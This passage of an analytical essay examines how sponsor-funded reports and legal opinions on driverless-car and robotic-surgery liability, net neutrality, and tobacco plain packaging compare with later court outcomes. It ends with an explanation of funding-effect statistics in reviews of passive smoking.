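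Both numbers can be right. The Chamber's lawyers took theirs from the company's annual report. It covers only lawsuits in progress on one date, which involved about a hundred patients. The trial lawyers' number includes claims the company had already settled. Each settlement lowers the Chamber's number but not the trial lawyers', so a company that settles quickly will look safe by the Chamber's measure however many people it has injured.

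Neither sponsor says how many operations surgeons had performed with the machine. Three thousand claims would be alarming after 50,000 operations and much less so after several million.

The background details also favor opposite sides. The Chamber's lawyers introduce the lawsuits by noting that some law firms advertise on television for victims of "robotic surgery malpractice". The trial lawyers mention 70 deaths in five years among reports of problems with the surgery, and two insurers who accused the company of hiding more than 700 injury claims when it applied for cover. An advertisement doesn't make the resulting claim false, a report of a death after surgery doesn't establish that the robot caused it, and the insurers' accusation doesn't prove that the company hid claims.

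Only the Chamber's lawyers discuss the most important court decision on the da Vinci. A jury had cleared Intuitive Surgical, but in February 2017 the Supreme Court of Washington State held that the company had a duty to warn the hospital about the machine's risks. Under the usual rule, warning the surgeon is enough. The parties then settled. The Chamber's lawyers treat the ruling as a mistake that other courts should avoid. The trial lawyers may have left it out only because their report came out the same month.

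### Crashes on the road

Both sponsors accept that driverless cars could cut crashes by up to 90% and save about 30,000 American lives a year. The Chamber's lawyers attribute the estimate to "researchers". The special edition's endnote leads to a 2015 article by two writers at the consultancy McKinsey. The trial lawyers attribute it to "some experts" and put it next to the statistic that human factors, mostly driver error, are the critical reason for 94% of crashes.

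Removing the human driver prevents all those crashes only if the computer makes no new mistakes. The trial lawyers know that it will make some. They mention cars that mistook tumbleweed, exhaust fumes and car wash brushes for imminent danger, but they don't adjust the 90%. The Chamber's lawyers cite a lower estimate alongside the 90% figure. It comes from a 2013 study by the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, which estimated that self-driving cars would save 22,000 lives a year once they made up nine in ten cars.

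The two sponsors' agreement on the figure adds little to the evidence from McKinsey, because both had reasons to prefer a large one. The Chamber's main argument is that the more lives driverless cars will save, the worse it is if lawsuits delay them. The trial lawyers argue that if crashes become as rare as manufacturers predict, manufacturers can afford to pay for all of them.

The two sponsors agree less about particular crashes. In May 2016 Joshua Brown died when his Tesla, steering itself on the Autopilot system, drove into the side of a truck. The Chamber's lawyers write that he reportedly relied entirely on Autopilot, which was not intended to be used that way. They also report that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, found no defect and thought Brown had had time to brake. In their chapter on blame, the trial lawyers quote Tesla's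 reminder that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, but leave out the regulator's finding, which came out a month before their report.

The trial lawyers have a good argument about such crashes, which they call the handover problem. In a 2015 NHTSA study, people took an average of 17 seconds to respond to a request to take back control of a car. At 60 miles an hour, a car covers more than a quarter of a mile in that time. A rule that makes the human responsible from the moment the alarm sounds would punish people for not reacting faster than they can. The trial lawyers borrow a phrase from the anthropologist M. C. Elish, who calls the human in such a system a "moral crumple zone" because the human absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. The Chamber's lawyers ask whether a driver who falls asleep could sue because the car failed to wake him, and they think it unreasonable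 to rely completely on such a device. Their example draws attention to the driver's carelessness rather than to the flaw in the car's design that the 17-second study suggests.

### Ceiling or floor

For now, both sponsors want courts to apply existing law case by case. The trial lawyers think reform is unnecessary in the short term, and the Chamber's lawyers wrote in 2018 that traditional principles "adequately address most claims" about new technology. The sponsors disagree about what should happen if existing law stops working well.

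The Chamber opposes extending liability beyond existing law. Silverman and colleagues recommend that courts not expand liability for new products and that legislatures not create new private rights to sue. If liability threatens a technology's survival, they want legislators to limit it with "reasonable constraints". Their model is a 2017 Georgia law limiting what passengers on private spacecraft could sue for. They also want federal agencies to say clearly that their rules override state law.

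The trial lawyers treat existing law as a minimum. They oppose preemption, immunity for manufacturers, and schemes that would let car makers certify their own safety and use the certificate as a defence in court. If the law does change, they want it to move to strict liability, which "may one day prove the most efficient" system. Lawyers on both sides can therefore truthfully say they trust the courts.

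The trial lawyers are vague about what strict liability would mean. In one place they write that manufacturers would take responsibility for all crashes their cars cause. That goes well beyond ordinary product liability, in which the victim must still prove a defect. Elsewhere they describe a rule based on the expectation that a product will not be "unreasonably dangerous", which is close to existing law in most states. A reader who finds the second version reasonable may not notice that they also describe the first.

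In February 2016 a Google car pulled out in front of a city bus in California and scraped its side. Both sponsors use the crash to support their preferred rule. Silverman and colleagues favour negligence, and would ask whether a careful driver would have merged, given the speed of the bus and the space in front of it. The trial lawyers would make the company pay without asking which line of code was responsible. Google would probably lose under either rule, and neither requires an expert to search the software. If the car had driven as carefully as any human could and still hit someone, the victim would bear the loss under the Chamber's rule, and the manufacturer would bear it under the trial lawyers' broader rule.

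The Chamber's lawyers also raise two alternatives to lawsuits. One is no-fault insurance, in which a driver's own insurer pays regardless of who caused the crash. They write that a dozen states have used it since the 1970s and that others can learn from the experience. The trial lawyers give more of that history. Twenty-seven states had adopted no-fault by the end of the 1970s, and many later repealed it. Researchers at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, found that over 20 years premiums in no-fault states rose to 50% above those elsewhere. The Chamber's lawyers should have mentioned this, even if a scheme designed for driverless cars might do better.

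Their other alternative is a fund like the one Congress set up in 1986 for people injured by vaccines. Silverman and colleagues credit it with higher immunisation rates, stable supplies and lower prices. The trial lawyers judge it by how it treats the injured, and object that fewer than a third of claimants receive compensation. They don't consider whether the rate is low because many claims are weak.

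The larger dispute is over whether liability slows innovation, and neither side measures the effect. The trial lawyers point out that by 2016, 19 large companies were planning driverless or nearly driverless cars, and that Google, Volvo and Mercedes-Benz had promised to accept full liability for them. This shows that liability had not stopped the industry, but not how much faster the companies would have moved with less of it. The Chamber's lawyers rely mainly on commentators who predicted that lawsuits could derail the technology.

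### The Chamber's survey

In February 2017 the U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform surveyed 1,502 American adults online about driverless cars and lawsuits. It wrote the questions itself and ran them through Google Consumer Surveys, where people answer questions in exchange for access to articles or credit towards apps and music. People answering to get access to an article have little reason to think hard about liability law.

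The institute reported that 82% disagreed that "lawsuits and lawyers" were the best way to regulate emerging technologies, such as driverless cars. The wording favours disagreement. A person could value lawsuits without thinking them the *best* way to regulate technology. The statement is also about regulation, when the main purpose of an injury lawsuit is to compensate somebody, and it mentions lawyers, whom many people dislike, but not injured people.

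Most importantly, the statement names no alternative. Someone who wanted a federal agency to test every driverless car before sale would have disagreed with it, as would someone who wanted no regulation at all, and the institute counted both in its 82%. In the institute's press release, *Overwhelming Majority of Consumers Feel Lawsuits Should Not "Regulate" Technology*, Rickard concluded that the public does not want "regulation through litigation". In the same release, Day warned against overregulation, which the published results don't cover.

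In a second result, 77% of respondents thought lawsuits would impede innovation. They may have been sincere, but they had no special knowledge, and a person can think that lawsuits slow innovation but are still worth having. A more useful survey would have described a crash and asked who should pay the victim's medical bills.

*U.S. Chamber Hosts Emerging Technologies and Torts of the Future Event* (April 2018), a U.S. Chamber of Commerce release, announced a "new survey" in which nearly 82% of respondents thought lawsuits were not the best way to regulate such technology. The release gives no survey dates or sample size, so readers can't tell whether the Chamber surveyed new people or reused the earlier result.

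According to ITS Digest's *Survey Says* (2020), Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that lobbies for stricter vehicle rules, also paid for a survey of more than 2,000 adults. Of those surveyed, 85% were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars and 71% supported minimum safety requirements. "Concerned" is an easy word to agree with, since it covers everything from mild unease to terror. The results don't contradict the Chamber's, because the same person could tell one pollster that lawsuits are a bad way to regulate and the other that the government should set safety rules.

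### RAND and Brookings as a check

Two older studies help in judging both sponsors, because both cite them. Kalra, Anderson and Wachs wrote *Liability and Regulation of Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (2009) at RAND for a transport research programme at the University of California, in cooperation with the state and federal transport departments. One of the two RAND units involved, the Institute for Civil Justice, also takes grants from companies, trade and professional associations, and individuals. It pools the money and requires peer review, which should weaken any single donor's influence over a study. The preface does not name the donors.

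Villasenor, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* (2014) for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The paper ends with Brookings's statement that it does "high-quality, independent research", but a reader can't learn from that who pays for the research. RAND and Brookings are better checks on the two sponsors than the sponsors are on each other, though a reader can't rule out that RAND and Brookings have corporate money behind them.

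The two studies differ over preemption. Kalra and colleagues expected manufacturers' liability to rise, which might delay a useful technology. They suggested that Congress consider overriding state lawsuits as part of a full federal system of regulation. Villasenor thought the courts had adapted well to earlier inventions and would do so again. He wrote that overriding state law would be a mistake, "to put it mildly".

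Silverman and colleagues quote both studies selectively. They quote Kalra and colleagues as writing that preemption "could speed" the technology (the original has "might") and "should be considered", if a comprehensive federal system accompanies it. They leave out the start of the sentence, where Kalra and colleagues write that preemption "has important disadvantages". Those disadvantages were reliance on a single institution to get the standards right and the loss of access to the courts. The Chamber's lawyers keep the condition about federal regulation, but a few pages later they welcome voluntary federal guidance that discourages states from making their own rules, which falls far short of a comprehensive system.

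The Chamber's lawyers treat Villasenor less fairly. They quote him on the "complex questions of liability" that human drivers and manufacturers will share, to support their view that the transition will be difficult. They don't mention that he expected the courts to resolve those questions, or that he opposed preemption, which they recommend. Villasenor also listed three news articles as examples of what he considered an exaggerated fear that liability would hold driverless cars back. The lawyers cite the same three articles as evidence for that fear.

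Villasenor and the Chamber's lawyers also describe the same state laws differently. The lawyers write that California and Nevada explicitly place liability for any accident on the "operator", meaning the person at the controls or whoever switched the system on. Villasenor, citing the same California section and Nevada chapter, says neither addresses liability. His reading seems more natural. A law can define who counts as the operator without deciding who pays for a crash, and the Chamber's lawyers describe only the definition.

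The American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' group, quotes Villasenor at length and represents his main conclusion fairly. But it lists as an example of immunity a Florida law that protects a car maker when another company later converts its car to drive itself, without mentioning that Villasenor supported such laws and regarded the idea as common sense. The association also writes that RAND had "signaled" to companies how to use preemption. In the passage it quotes, RAND predicts how courts would apply an earlier Supreme Court decision about airbags.

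Both sponsors quote Adam Thierer, a technology policy researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. The Chamber's lawyers cite his warning that lawsuits could derail driverless cars, and the trial lawyers cite his advice to "just leave it to the tort system". He held both views, since he wanted the courts to deal with the technology first and would have considered immunity later.

On this evidence, the Chamber's lawyers misuse their sources more seriously than the trial lawyers do, at least with RAND and Brookings. This is partly luck, since Villasenor happened to agree with the trial lawyers on the main point and they had less need to leave out parts of what he wrote. They did omit material when they had a reason to, such as the regulator's finding on Joshua Brown's Tesla.

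### How the predictions have fared

By the end of 2025, several of the predictions could be checked against real cases. The Chamber's lawyers had reported that highly automated cars would be widely available by 2025. That year Waymo, a sister company of Google, carried passengers without a driver in several American cities, but ordinary buyers couldn't purchase such a car. Waymo's own figures, covering more than 100 million miles, showed about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. This is encouraging for the estimate that both sponsors used, but the figures come from a company with an interest in the result and cover a limited set of cities.

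The federal bill that the Chamber supported would have overridden many state rules on vehicle design. It passed the House in 2017 but not the Senate, so state injury law stayed in force as Waymo grew, which counts against the claim that lawsuits would derail the technology. General Motors closed Cruise, its driverless taxi business, in December 2024, a year after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The company blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition, not liability.

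One well-known case seems to support the trial lawyers' warning about human scapegoats. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The Chamber's lawyers noted her dark clothing, the lack of a crosswalk and the distracted backup driver, and suggested that these facts may have led to Uber's quick settlement with her family. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but did charge the backup driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

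A Florida case had a more mixed result. In 2019 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot bent to look for a dropped phone, and the car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and the company said it would appeal. The jury evidently agreed with the Chamber's lawyers that a driver should not rely completely on such a system, and with the trial lawyers that a driver's doing so should not excuse the manufacturer. It decided the case under existing law on defective design and inadequate warnings, as both sponsors had expected courts to do.

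The trial lawyers had argued that product-liability suits cost so much that only people with the worst injuries could bring them. This case involved a death, so it doesn't answer that concern. Someone with a broken wrist and a similar complaint would still struggle to find a lawyer.

Legislators have since acted on points that both sponsors raised. The trial lawyers had asked whether a robot car could get a speeding ticket. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a car with no driver breaks a traffic rule. The European Union's new product-liability directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

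That presumption addresses much of the trial lawyers' worry about complexity without making manufacturers pay for every crash. The directive also weakens the defence that a learning machine wasn't defective when it left the factory, because European courts will have to consider what a product can learn after its sale when they decide whether it is defective. Silverman and colleagues expected that defence to defeat manufacturing-defect claims in America.

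## Commissioned papers followed to the regulator and the court

A prediction about a lawsuit can usually be checked sooner than one about driverless cars, which can take ten years, and judges explain their decisions in writing. American agencies also publish the papers that outsiders send them, so readers can sometimes trace a commissioned paper from its sponsor to the official who used it.

### Net neutrality and the two kinds of service

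Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic alike, without blocking or slowing websites or selling faster delivery. In the United States, the power of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, to require this depends on whether broadband is a "telecommunications service" or an "information service" under the Communications Act. A telecommunications service carries information of the user's choosing, unchanged, between points the user chooses, as a telephone line does. Its provider is a common carrier, which must deal with customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms. An information service offers a capability for storing, retrieving or processing information, and the FCC can't regulate its provider as a common carrier. In 2014 a federal appeals court threw out earlier net neutrality rules because the FCC had imposed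 them on companies that it did not classify as common carriers. The FCC therefore reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015. It reversed that decision in 2018 under President Trump and restored the classification in 2024 under President Biden.

### The paper on missing economists

In July 2016 a Californian advocacy group called CALinnovates filed a white paper with the FCC. Gerald Faulhaber, a former chief economist of the FCC, and Hal Singer, an economic consultant, wrote the paper, which disclosed that the group had paid for it. They argued that economists had once guided the agency but had since lost influence to populism, most obviously in the 2015 net neutrality decision. A week later, Senator John Thune cited the paper at a congressional hearing, and in August the group filed it again in a separate proceeding.

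Winseck and Pooley (2017), in *A Curious Tale of Economics and Common Carriage*, investigated the sponsor, CALinnovates. It presented itself as a coalition of Californian technology companies, but its members included Dallas-based AT&T, and Cisco was the only Silicon Valley giant among them. Its first director left after a few months to work for AT&T. In 2014, when AT&T was fighting the FCC's plans, the group campaigned against them too, and its budget nearly tripled to $1.7 million. Its director refused to say how much of the money came from AT&T, so it is unclear whether the company paid for most of the group's work or only part of it.

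In late March 2017 the *International Journal of Communication*, a peer-reviewed journal, published a shorter version with Augustus Urschel as a third author. At first the article mentioned neither CALinnovates nor the earlier white papers. Five days later Ajit Pai, the FCC's new chairman, gave a speech that cited the white paper twice without mentioning who had paid for it. He announced that the FCC would set up an Office of Economics and Data. Singer tweeted that he was dancing on his chair, according to InsideSources (2017).

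Later in April, Pai announced his plan to undo the 2015 decision. The FCC's *Restoring Internet Freedom* (2017) made the case for it and proposed returning broadband to the "information service" category. Winseck and Pooley write that Pai used the paper on missing economists to justify the repeal, but the documents support a narrower claim. According to Winseck and Pooley's own references, the proposal cited other work by Singer, on how the 2015 rules had affected investment. It also included a section on costs and benefits, which Faulhaber and Singer's article had urged the FCC to analyse, but agencies have many reasons to include one. Pai had voted against the 2015 rules, and cited Singer in his dissent, more than a year before the white paper existed, so he did not need it to change his mind about net neutrality. Faulhaber and Singer gave him an expert's reason for reorganising the agency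 and a general complaint about his predecessors that suited the repeal.

Winseck and Pooley use the term "information laundering" for the whole sequence in which an industry group pays for research, a journal publishes it, and an official cites it as scholarship. As with money, each step makes the origin harder to see. The term describes the journal version well but fits Pai's speech less well, because by their account he cited the white paper, which included a funding note. Thune had also used the paper in Congress long before any journal accepted it. The journal mattered more to later readers. Jamison's *The 'Welcome Return' Of Economics At The FCC* relies on the three economists for its evidence that economic analysis had declined at the agency, so someone who reads only that commentary is two steps away from CALinnovates.

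### The explanation and the legal letters

Winseck and Pooley found the white papers by searching for the article's title online, and asked its authors on Twitter about the missing disclosure. The authors replied that they had removed it to keep the paper anonymous for review. Journals often ask for this, which explains why the referees didn't see the disclosure but not why readers didn't. The journal then added one sentence thanking CALinnovates for funding. Few readers would have known what CALinnovates was, and the sentence did not mention AT&T or the earlier white papers.

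Faulhaber, Singer and Urschel (2017), in *Rebuttal of Reply to Our Article*, put the omission down to a "brief hiccup". They also wrote that, to their knowledge, CALinnovates had never argued for a larger role for economics at the FCC. But the group introduced the paper on its website, in *The Curious Absence of Economic Analysis at the Federal Communications Commission*, by criticising the agency's "recent divergence from policymaking grounded in facts and analysis". They said, too, that their article did not discuss the merits of net neutrality. It did so at least in passing, repeating Singer's finding that the 2015 decision had slowed investment and praising the milder rules that the FCC had abandoned as an "elegant, light-touch solution".

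None of this settles whether the FCC had neglected economics. The article's numbers were poor. It counted 46 working papers by FCC staff between the 1980s and 2012, while Winseck and Pooley counted 86. Only six of those dated from the 1990s, which the article called the peak of economic analysis. The article also pointed to a drop in economics seminars to four in 2015. Winseck and Pooley found five that year and 19 the next, so 2015 looks like a convenient choice. The number of economists at the agency had held steady at about 60.

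The complaint had some basis, though. Tim Brennan, the FCC's chief economist in 2014, had called the making of the 2015 decision an "economics-free zone". Winseck and Pooley stress that he later described this as a joke and regretted it. Brookings' *Creating an Economics Sensitive Zone at the FCC* adds that he had also explained the phrase to mean that "a fair amount of the economics was wrong, unsupported, or irrelevant". It also notes that the chief economist served only briefly and did not report directly to the chairman. It is plausible that the FCC could have plenty of economists and still give them little attention, but counting seminars is a bad way to test this weaker claim.

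Winseck and Pooley also took a side. They said nobody had paid them, but they wanted strong net neutrality rules and wrote as if the article's sponsor explained all its flaws. Unpaid critics can be partisan, so readers should check their numbers too. The numbers Winseck and Pooley disputed were easy to look up on the FCC's website.

In late May 2017, Winseck and Pooley sent a draft of their reply to the economists whose article they were criticizing, and CALinnovates responded through lawyers. According to their account in the Benton Institute's *Information Laundering, Economists and Ajit Pai's Race*, the lawyers first wrote to the journal's editor, Larry Gross, that the reply was potentially libellous, and asked the journal to delete the discussion of CALinnovates and disclose who had funded the critics. A second letter listed 13 complaints. In a third, also sent to the chief lawyer of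 the University of Southern California, which hosts the journal, a different law firm warned the university of "significant liability" if the reply came out. Gross asked the critics to document only the facts the lawyers had disputed, and published the reply with the economists' rebuttal after it.

The letters show that, after its study was published, the sponsor tried to control what someone else wrote about it. A smaller journal without a university's lawyers might have dropped the reply without readers knowing it existed.

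### Two former Solicitors General make a forecast

In September 2023, the Democrats had just gained a majority at the FCC and were likely to revive net neutrality. Verrilli and Gershengorn (2023) advised against it in *Title II "Net Neutrality" Broadband Rules Would Breach Major Questions Doctrine*. Both had been Solicitor General under President Obama, Gershengorn in an acting capacity, and had argued the federal government's cases in the Supreme Court. The first page disclosed that USTelecom and NCTA, trade associations for broadband and cable companies, had paid for the analysis and that both lawyers had represented broadband providers.

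The forecast relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency may not decide a matter of vast economic and political significance unless Congress has clearly authorised it to. Verrilli and Gershengorn argued that net neutrality was obviously such a matter because it affected every internet user, had drawn millions of public comments, and had been the subject of several failed bills in Congress. They then argued that the Communications Act did not clearly authorise the FCC to decide it. In *Brand X* (2005), the Supreme Court had called the term "telecommunications service" ambiguous when applied to broadband. The Court had let the FCC choose the classification that brought lighter regulation, since courts at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a rule known as *Chevron* deference. Under the major questions doctrine, the same ambiguity would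 count against the FCC when it chose the classification that brought heavier regulation.

Two D.C. Circuit judges had read the 2005 case the opposite way. In *United States Telecom Assoc. v. FCC* (2017), they wrote that the FCC had clear authority and that the Supreme Court had "specifically told us so". Verrilli and Gershengorn mentioned this opinion and said why they disagreed, as a fair legal analysis should. They sided with a dissent in the same case by Brett Kavanaugh, who had since joined the Supreme Court.

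The writers were less careful in stating how sure they were. On their first page they wrote that the Supreme Court was "likely" to strike down the new rules, but also that any attempt to impose such rules "would be struck down". In the conclusion they called the result "preordained". USTelecom used the more confident version on its website, writing that the rules "would ultimately be struck down by the Supreme Court". Its summary mentioned the writers' positions under Obama but not that USTelecom had paid them.

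They also recommended instead writing gentler rules under a different section of the law, section 706. In a footnote they cited the 2014 appeals court decision as support, since that court had accepted section 706 as a source of authority. They didn't mention that the same court had also thrown out most of the FCC's rules, an omission that made the sponsors' preferred path look easier and safer than it was.

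The forecast reached the public without its funding note. In *Net Neutrality Rules Face Major Questions Buzzsaw at High Court*, a Bloomberg Law opinion article, the two lawyers said they thought the doctrine was wrong but that net neutrality couldn't survive it. The American Prospect (2023) reported that the article did not disclose the trade associations' money, and that a Bloomberg news story about it disclosed the funding only after the magazine asked. The lawyers' dislike of the doctrine probably made them more persuasive, since they seemed to be giving their own side bad news, and it would also have made them an excellent choice for a sponsor, however sincere they were.

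The *Prospect* also interviewed Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for net neutrality. He thought that Kavanaugh would vote against the rules but that four other justices might not join him, because some had written approvingly about common carriage and Chief Justice Roberts treated the major questions doctrine as an exception for rare cases. The magazine wrongly reported that the Supreme Court had upheld net neutrality in 2015. An appeals court upheld the 2015 rules in 2016, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case.

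### What the courts did

In April 2024 the FCC adopted the new rules anyway. Two months later, in *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court abolished *Chevron* deference, so judges had to decide for themselves what the Communications Act meant. Providers challenged the rules in several courts, and the panel that assigns such cases chose the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Cincinnati. The FCC tried and failed to move the case to the D.C. Circuit, which had upheld its 2015 rules.

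The white paper's reasoning initially succeeded in court. In August 2024, three judges of the Sixth Circuit suspended the rules while the case continued. They relied largely on the major questions doctrine, according to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment. They thought net neutrality was likely a major question and that the Act likely did not give the FCC the power to settle it.

Three other Sixth Circuit judges decided the full case, *In re MCP No. 185*, on 2 January 2025 and struck down the rules for a different reason. Their opinion is mostly about the words "offering of a capability" in the definition of an information service. The FCC had argued that broadband companies only carry data, and that Netflix or Google provides the information. The judges answered that a company can offer customers the capability of retrieving information without storing or processing it. A broadband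 connection provides that capability because it lets someone watch a film stored on Netflix's servers. The FCC objected that a telephone does the same, since a caller gets information from the person at the other end. The court replied that "information" in the Act means data stored in some medium, and that a telephone company only transmits speech as it happens.

Because they had reached that conclusion, the judges saw "no need" to consider the major questions doctrine. Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* suggests this may become common, because a court that no longer defers to agencies can often reject a rule without the doctrine.

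Verrilli and Gershengorn were therefore right that the rules would fall, but only partly right about why. They had argued that the Act was too unclear to support the rules, whereas the court thought the Act clearly contradicted them. Several of their supporting points about text and history do reappear in the ruling. Both they and the court noted that another part of the Act describes internet access as an information service, and that the FCC had long separated basic transmission from "enhanced" computer services. They had also recognized that *Chevron* deference was in decline.

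The difference in reasons matters to anyone who wanted to use the paper in other disputes. A ruling on the major questions doctrine could have helped challenge ambitious rules from other agencies, while a ruling on the meaning of "capability" affects little beyond how broadband is classified.

Verrilli and Gershengorn's forecast about the Supreme Court remains untested. The full Sixth Circuit refused to rehear the case in March 2025, according to Law360's *In re: MCP No. 185 Open Internet Rule*. The Trump administration now controlled the FCC and did not want to defend the rules. Only the public interest groups that had joined the case were left to appeal, and in August they announced they would not go to the Supreme Court. In Public Knowledge's *Public Interest Groups Decline To Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025), one of them, Free Press, blamed the change in control of the agency and justices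 it considered hostile "on this precise question". The groups' decision is some evidence that the forecast was right, since they acted as if they expected to lose. Another group, the Benton Institute, still expects to bring the issue to the Supreme Court in a future case.

They had also warned of "years of costly litigation". The decision came less than eight months after the rules were officially published, and the groups gave up about fifteen months after publication.

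Chance played a part in the outcome. If the D.C. Circuit had heard the case, the FCC might have won there, and the Supreme Court might then have taken it. If Kamala Harris had won the 2024 election, the FCC would probably have appealed. Verrilli and Gershengorn could not have known in 2023 which court would hear the case or who would win the election, so "preordained" was too strong, even though their forecast came true.

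### Legal opinions against plain cigarette packs

Plain packaging laws require tobacco companies to sell cigarettes in packs of one drab colour, with the brand name in standard lettering and no logo. The companies opposed these laws partly by commissioning legal opinions, which warned that governments would lose in international courts and might have to pay compensation.

In an early example from 1994, Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds commissioned an opinion from Carla Hills, until recently the chief American trade negotiator, while a committee of the Canadian parliament was considering plain cigarette packs. She advised that the measure would breach both the North American Free Trade Agreement and TRIPS, the new world treaty on intellectual property, and that Canada could owe the companies compensation. As with the two Solicitors General, the sponsors had found someone whose former job made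 the forecast hard to dismiss. Canada dropped the idea and didn't introduce plain packs until 2019. However, in a document from the same period, now in the tobacco archive, a company official privately concluded that existing treaties gave little protection.

In 2009 the Swiss law firm Lalive wrote a memorandum for Philip Morris forecasting how plain packaging would fare under international law. Its title states without qualification that plain packaging "is in Violation of WTO Members' International Obligations", although no country had passed a plain packaging law and no international tribunal had ruled on one. The WTO, or World Trade Organization, enforces TRIPS, its agreement on intellectual property, among its member countries.

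Australia passed the first plain packaging law for tobacco in 2011, and the tobacco industry and its allies challenged it in three places. In 2012 the Australian High Court rejected, by six judges to one, the companies' claim that the law took their property without fair payment. That case was about Australia's constitution, so it didn't test the arguments in the Lalive memo.

Philip Morris also brought an arbitration under an investment treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. In December 2015 the tribunal refused to hear the claim. The company had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary when a dispute over plain packaging was already foreseeable, and the tribunal considered this an abuse of the treaty. Australia won, but the tribunal did not decide whether plain packaging broke the treaty's rules. The outcome was therefore not a defeat for the industry's legal opinions,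 just as the Sixth Circuit's ruling was not a victory for the major questions doctrine.

In July 2016 another tribunal did rule on the merits of a similar claim, against Uruguay, which had required health warnings on 80% of each pack and limited each brand to a single version. The tribunal rejected Philip Morris's claims, with one of the three arbitrators dissenting in part. Uruguay's rules left logos on the packs, so the case is helpful but indirect evidence about plain packaging.

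Lalive's forecast was right about the forum and the treaty but wrong about the result. Several tobacco-growing countries complained about Australia's law at the WTO, where a panel ruled for Australia in June 2018 and the Appellate Body upheld the decision in June 2020. On one of the main legal questions, the panel held that TRIPS lets trademark owners stop other people from using their marks but doesn't guarantee that the owners may use them. TRIPS also forbids governments from "unjustifiably" hindering the use of trademarks, and the panel found that Australia's health reasons were sufficient justification.

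The answer came almost eleven years after the memo. For part of that time, the threat that governments would lose in court helped the industry, whether or not it was well founded. In 2013, for example, New Zealand's government announced that it would introduce plain packaging but would wait to see how Australia fared in the courts.

### Why these cases can't give an accuracy rate

A court or tribunal tested two of the forecasts, and one was right about the result. Two cases are too few to say much about accuracy, since the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 99%.

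Adding more famous cases would not help much, because they are a biased sample. Clients can keep discouraging opinions private, so the published ones will look overconfident as a group even if each lawyer wrote honestly. Critics then remember the failures of sponsors they dislike, and the sponsors remember the successes.

There is also no ruling when an opinion succeeds in deterring the government. Hills's forecast about Canada was never tested, because Canada backed down. If the FCC had followed Verrilli and Gershengorn's advice in 2023, there would have been no rules to strike down, and nobody would have known whether their warning was sound. The opinions that reach a court are the ones that failed to deter the government. They may be weaker opinions that governments had good reason to ignore, or the governments may just have been stubborn.

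A useful study would start with a fixed list, such as every legal opinion filed in a set of rulemakings that ended in court. Before each ruling, researchers would record the predicted result, the reason, the court and how certain the author claimed to be. They would also need unpaid opinions on the same cases for comparison. The share of paid opinions that came true would be a misleading measure, because if both sides in every case commissioned an opinion and each predicted its own victory, exactly half would be right, however biased they were. A better sign of bias would be opinions for the losing side that were as confident as those for the winning side.

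## Counting whether funding predicts conclusions

Health researchers have worked from fixed lists of studies since at least the 1990s. They choose a question, gather every published study on it, and record each study's funder and conclusion. A link between the two is called a funding effect. Ideally, the people who judge the conclusions don't know who paid, since someone who knows that a cigarette company paid for a paper may read a vague sentence as a denial of harm.

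### Reviews of passive smoking

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, of the University of California, published a count of 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. The articles dated from 1980 to 1995, and they found them by searching two medical databases and a collection of conference proceedings. A review article summarises other people's research, and its author decides which studies to include and how much weight to give each. It is therefore the kind of scientific writing closest to a legal memo, especially since very few of these reviewers followed a systematic method.

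Barnes and Bero sorted the reviews by whether their authors had ties to the tobacco industry. This is a broader test than whether the industry paid for a particular review, which readers could not tell from three-quarters of the articles. According to the BMJ news report *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998), 29 of the 31 reviews by authors with ties concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the 75 by other authors.

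| Authors | "Not harmful" | Any other conclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry ties | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Without such ties | 10 | 65 | 75 |

The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it didn't. Among authors with industry ties, the odds of concluding "not harmful" were 29 to 2, or 14.5. Among those without ties, they were 10 to 65, or about 0.154. The odds ratio is 14.5 divided by 0.154, or about 94. A ratio of 1 would mean that both groups reached the conclusion equally often.

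Passive smoking was found harmless by 94% of authors with ties and 13% of the others, so authors with ties were about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion. The odds ratio is 94 because odds rise steeply as a percentage approaches 100, which makes the two measures differ widely when an outcome is common. The BMJ confused them when it reported that reviewers with ties were "88 times more likely" to reach the conclusion. Researchers use odds ratios partly because the result is the same whether they start from the authors' ties or from their conclusions, and partly because the standard method of adjusting for other factors produces them.

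That adjustment explains why the published figure, which Bero gives as 88.4 in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, differs from the one worked out by hand. She and Barnes used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds while the others stay fixed. Their model included the quality of the review's methods, whether it was peer reviewed, which diseases it covered and its publication year.

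Peer review is one reason the adjustment was needed. Tobacco companies or their affiliates sponsored six of the eleven conferences on passive smoking that published proceedings between 1965 and 1993, and none of the eleven had peer review. In an earlier study, Bero and others found that 46% of the articles from these conferences agreed with the industry that tobacco was not harmful, against 20% of a random sample of journal articles. If conference papers leaned that way whoever wrote them, part of the odds ratio of 94 would reflect where the reviews appeared. But adjustment lowered the odds ratio only to 88, so the four factors explain very little of the gap.

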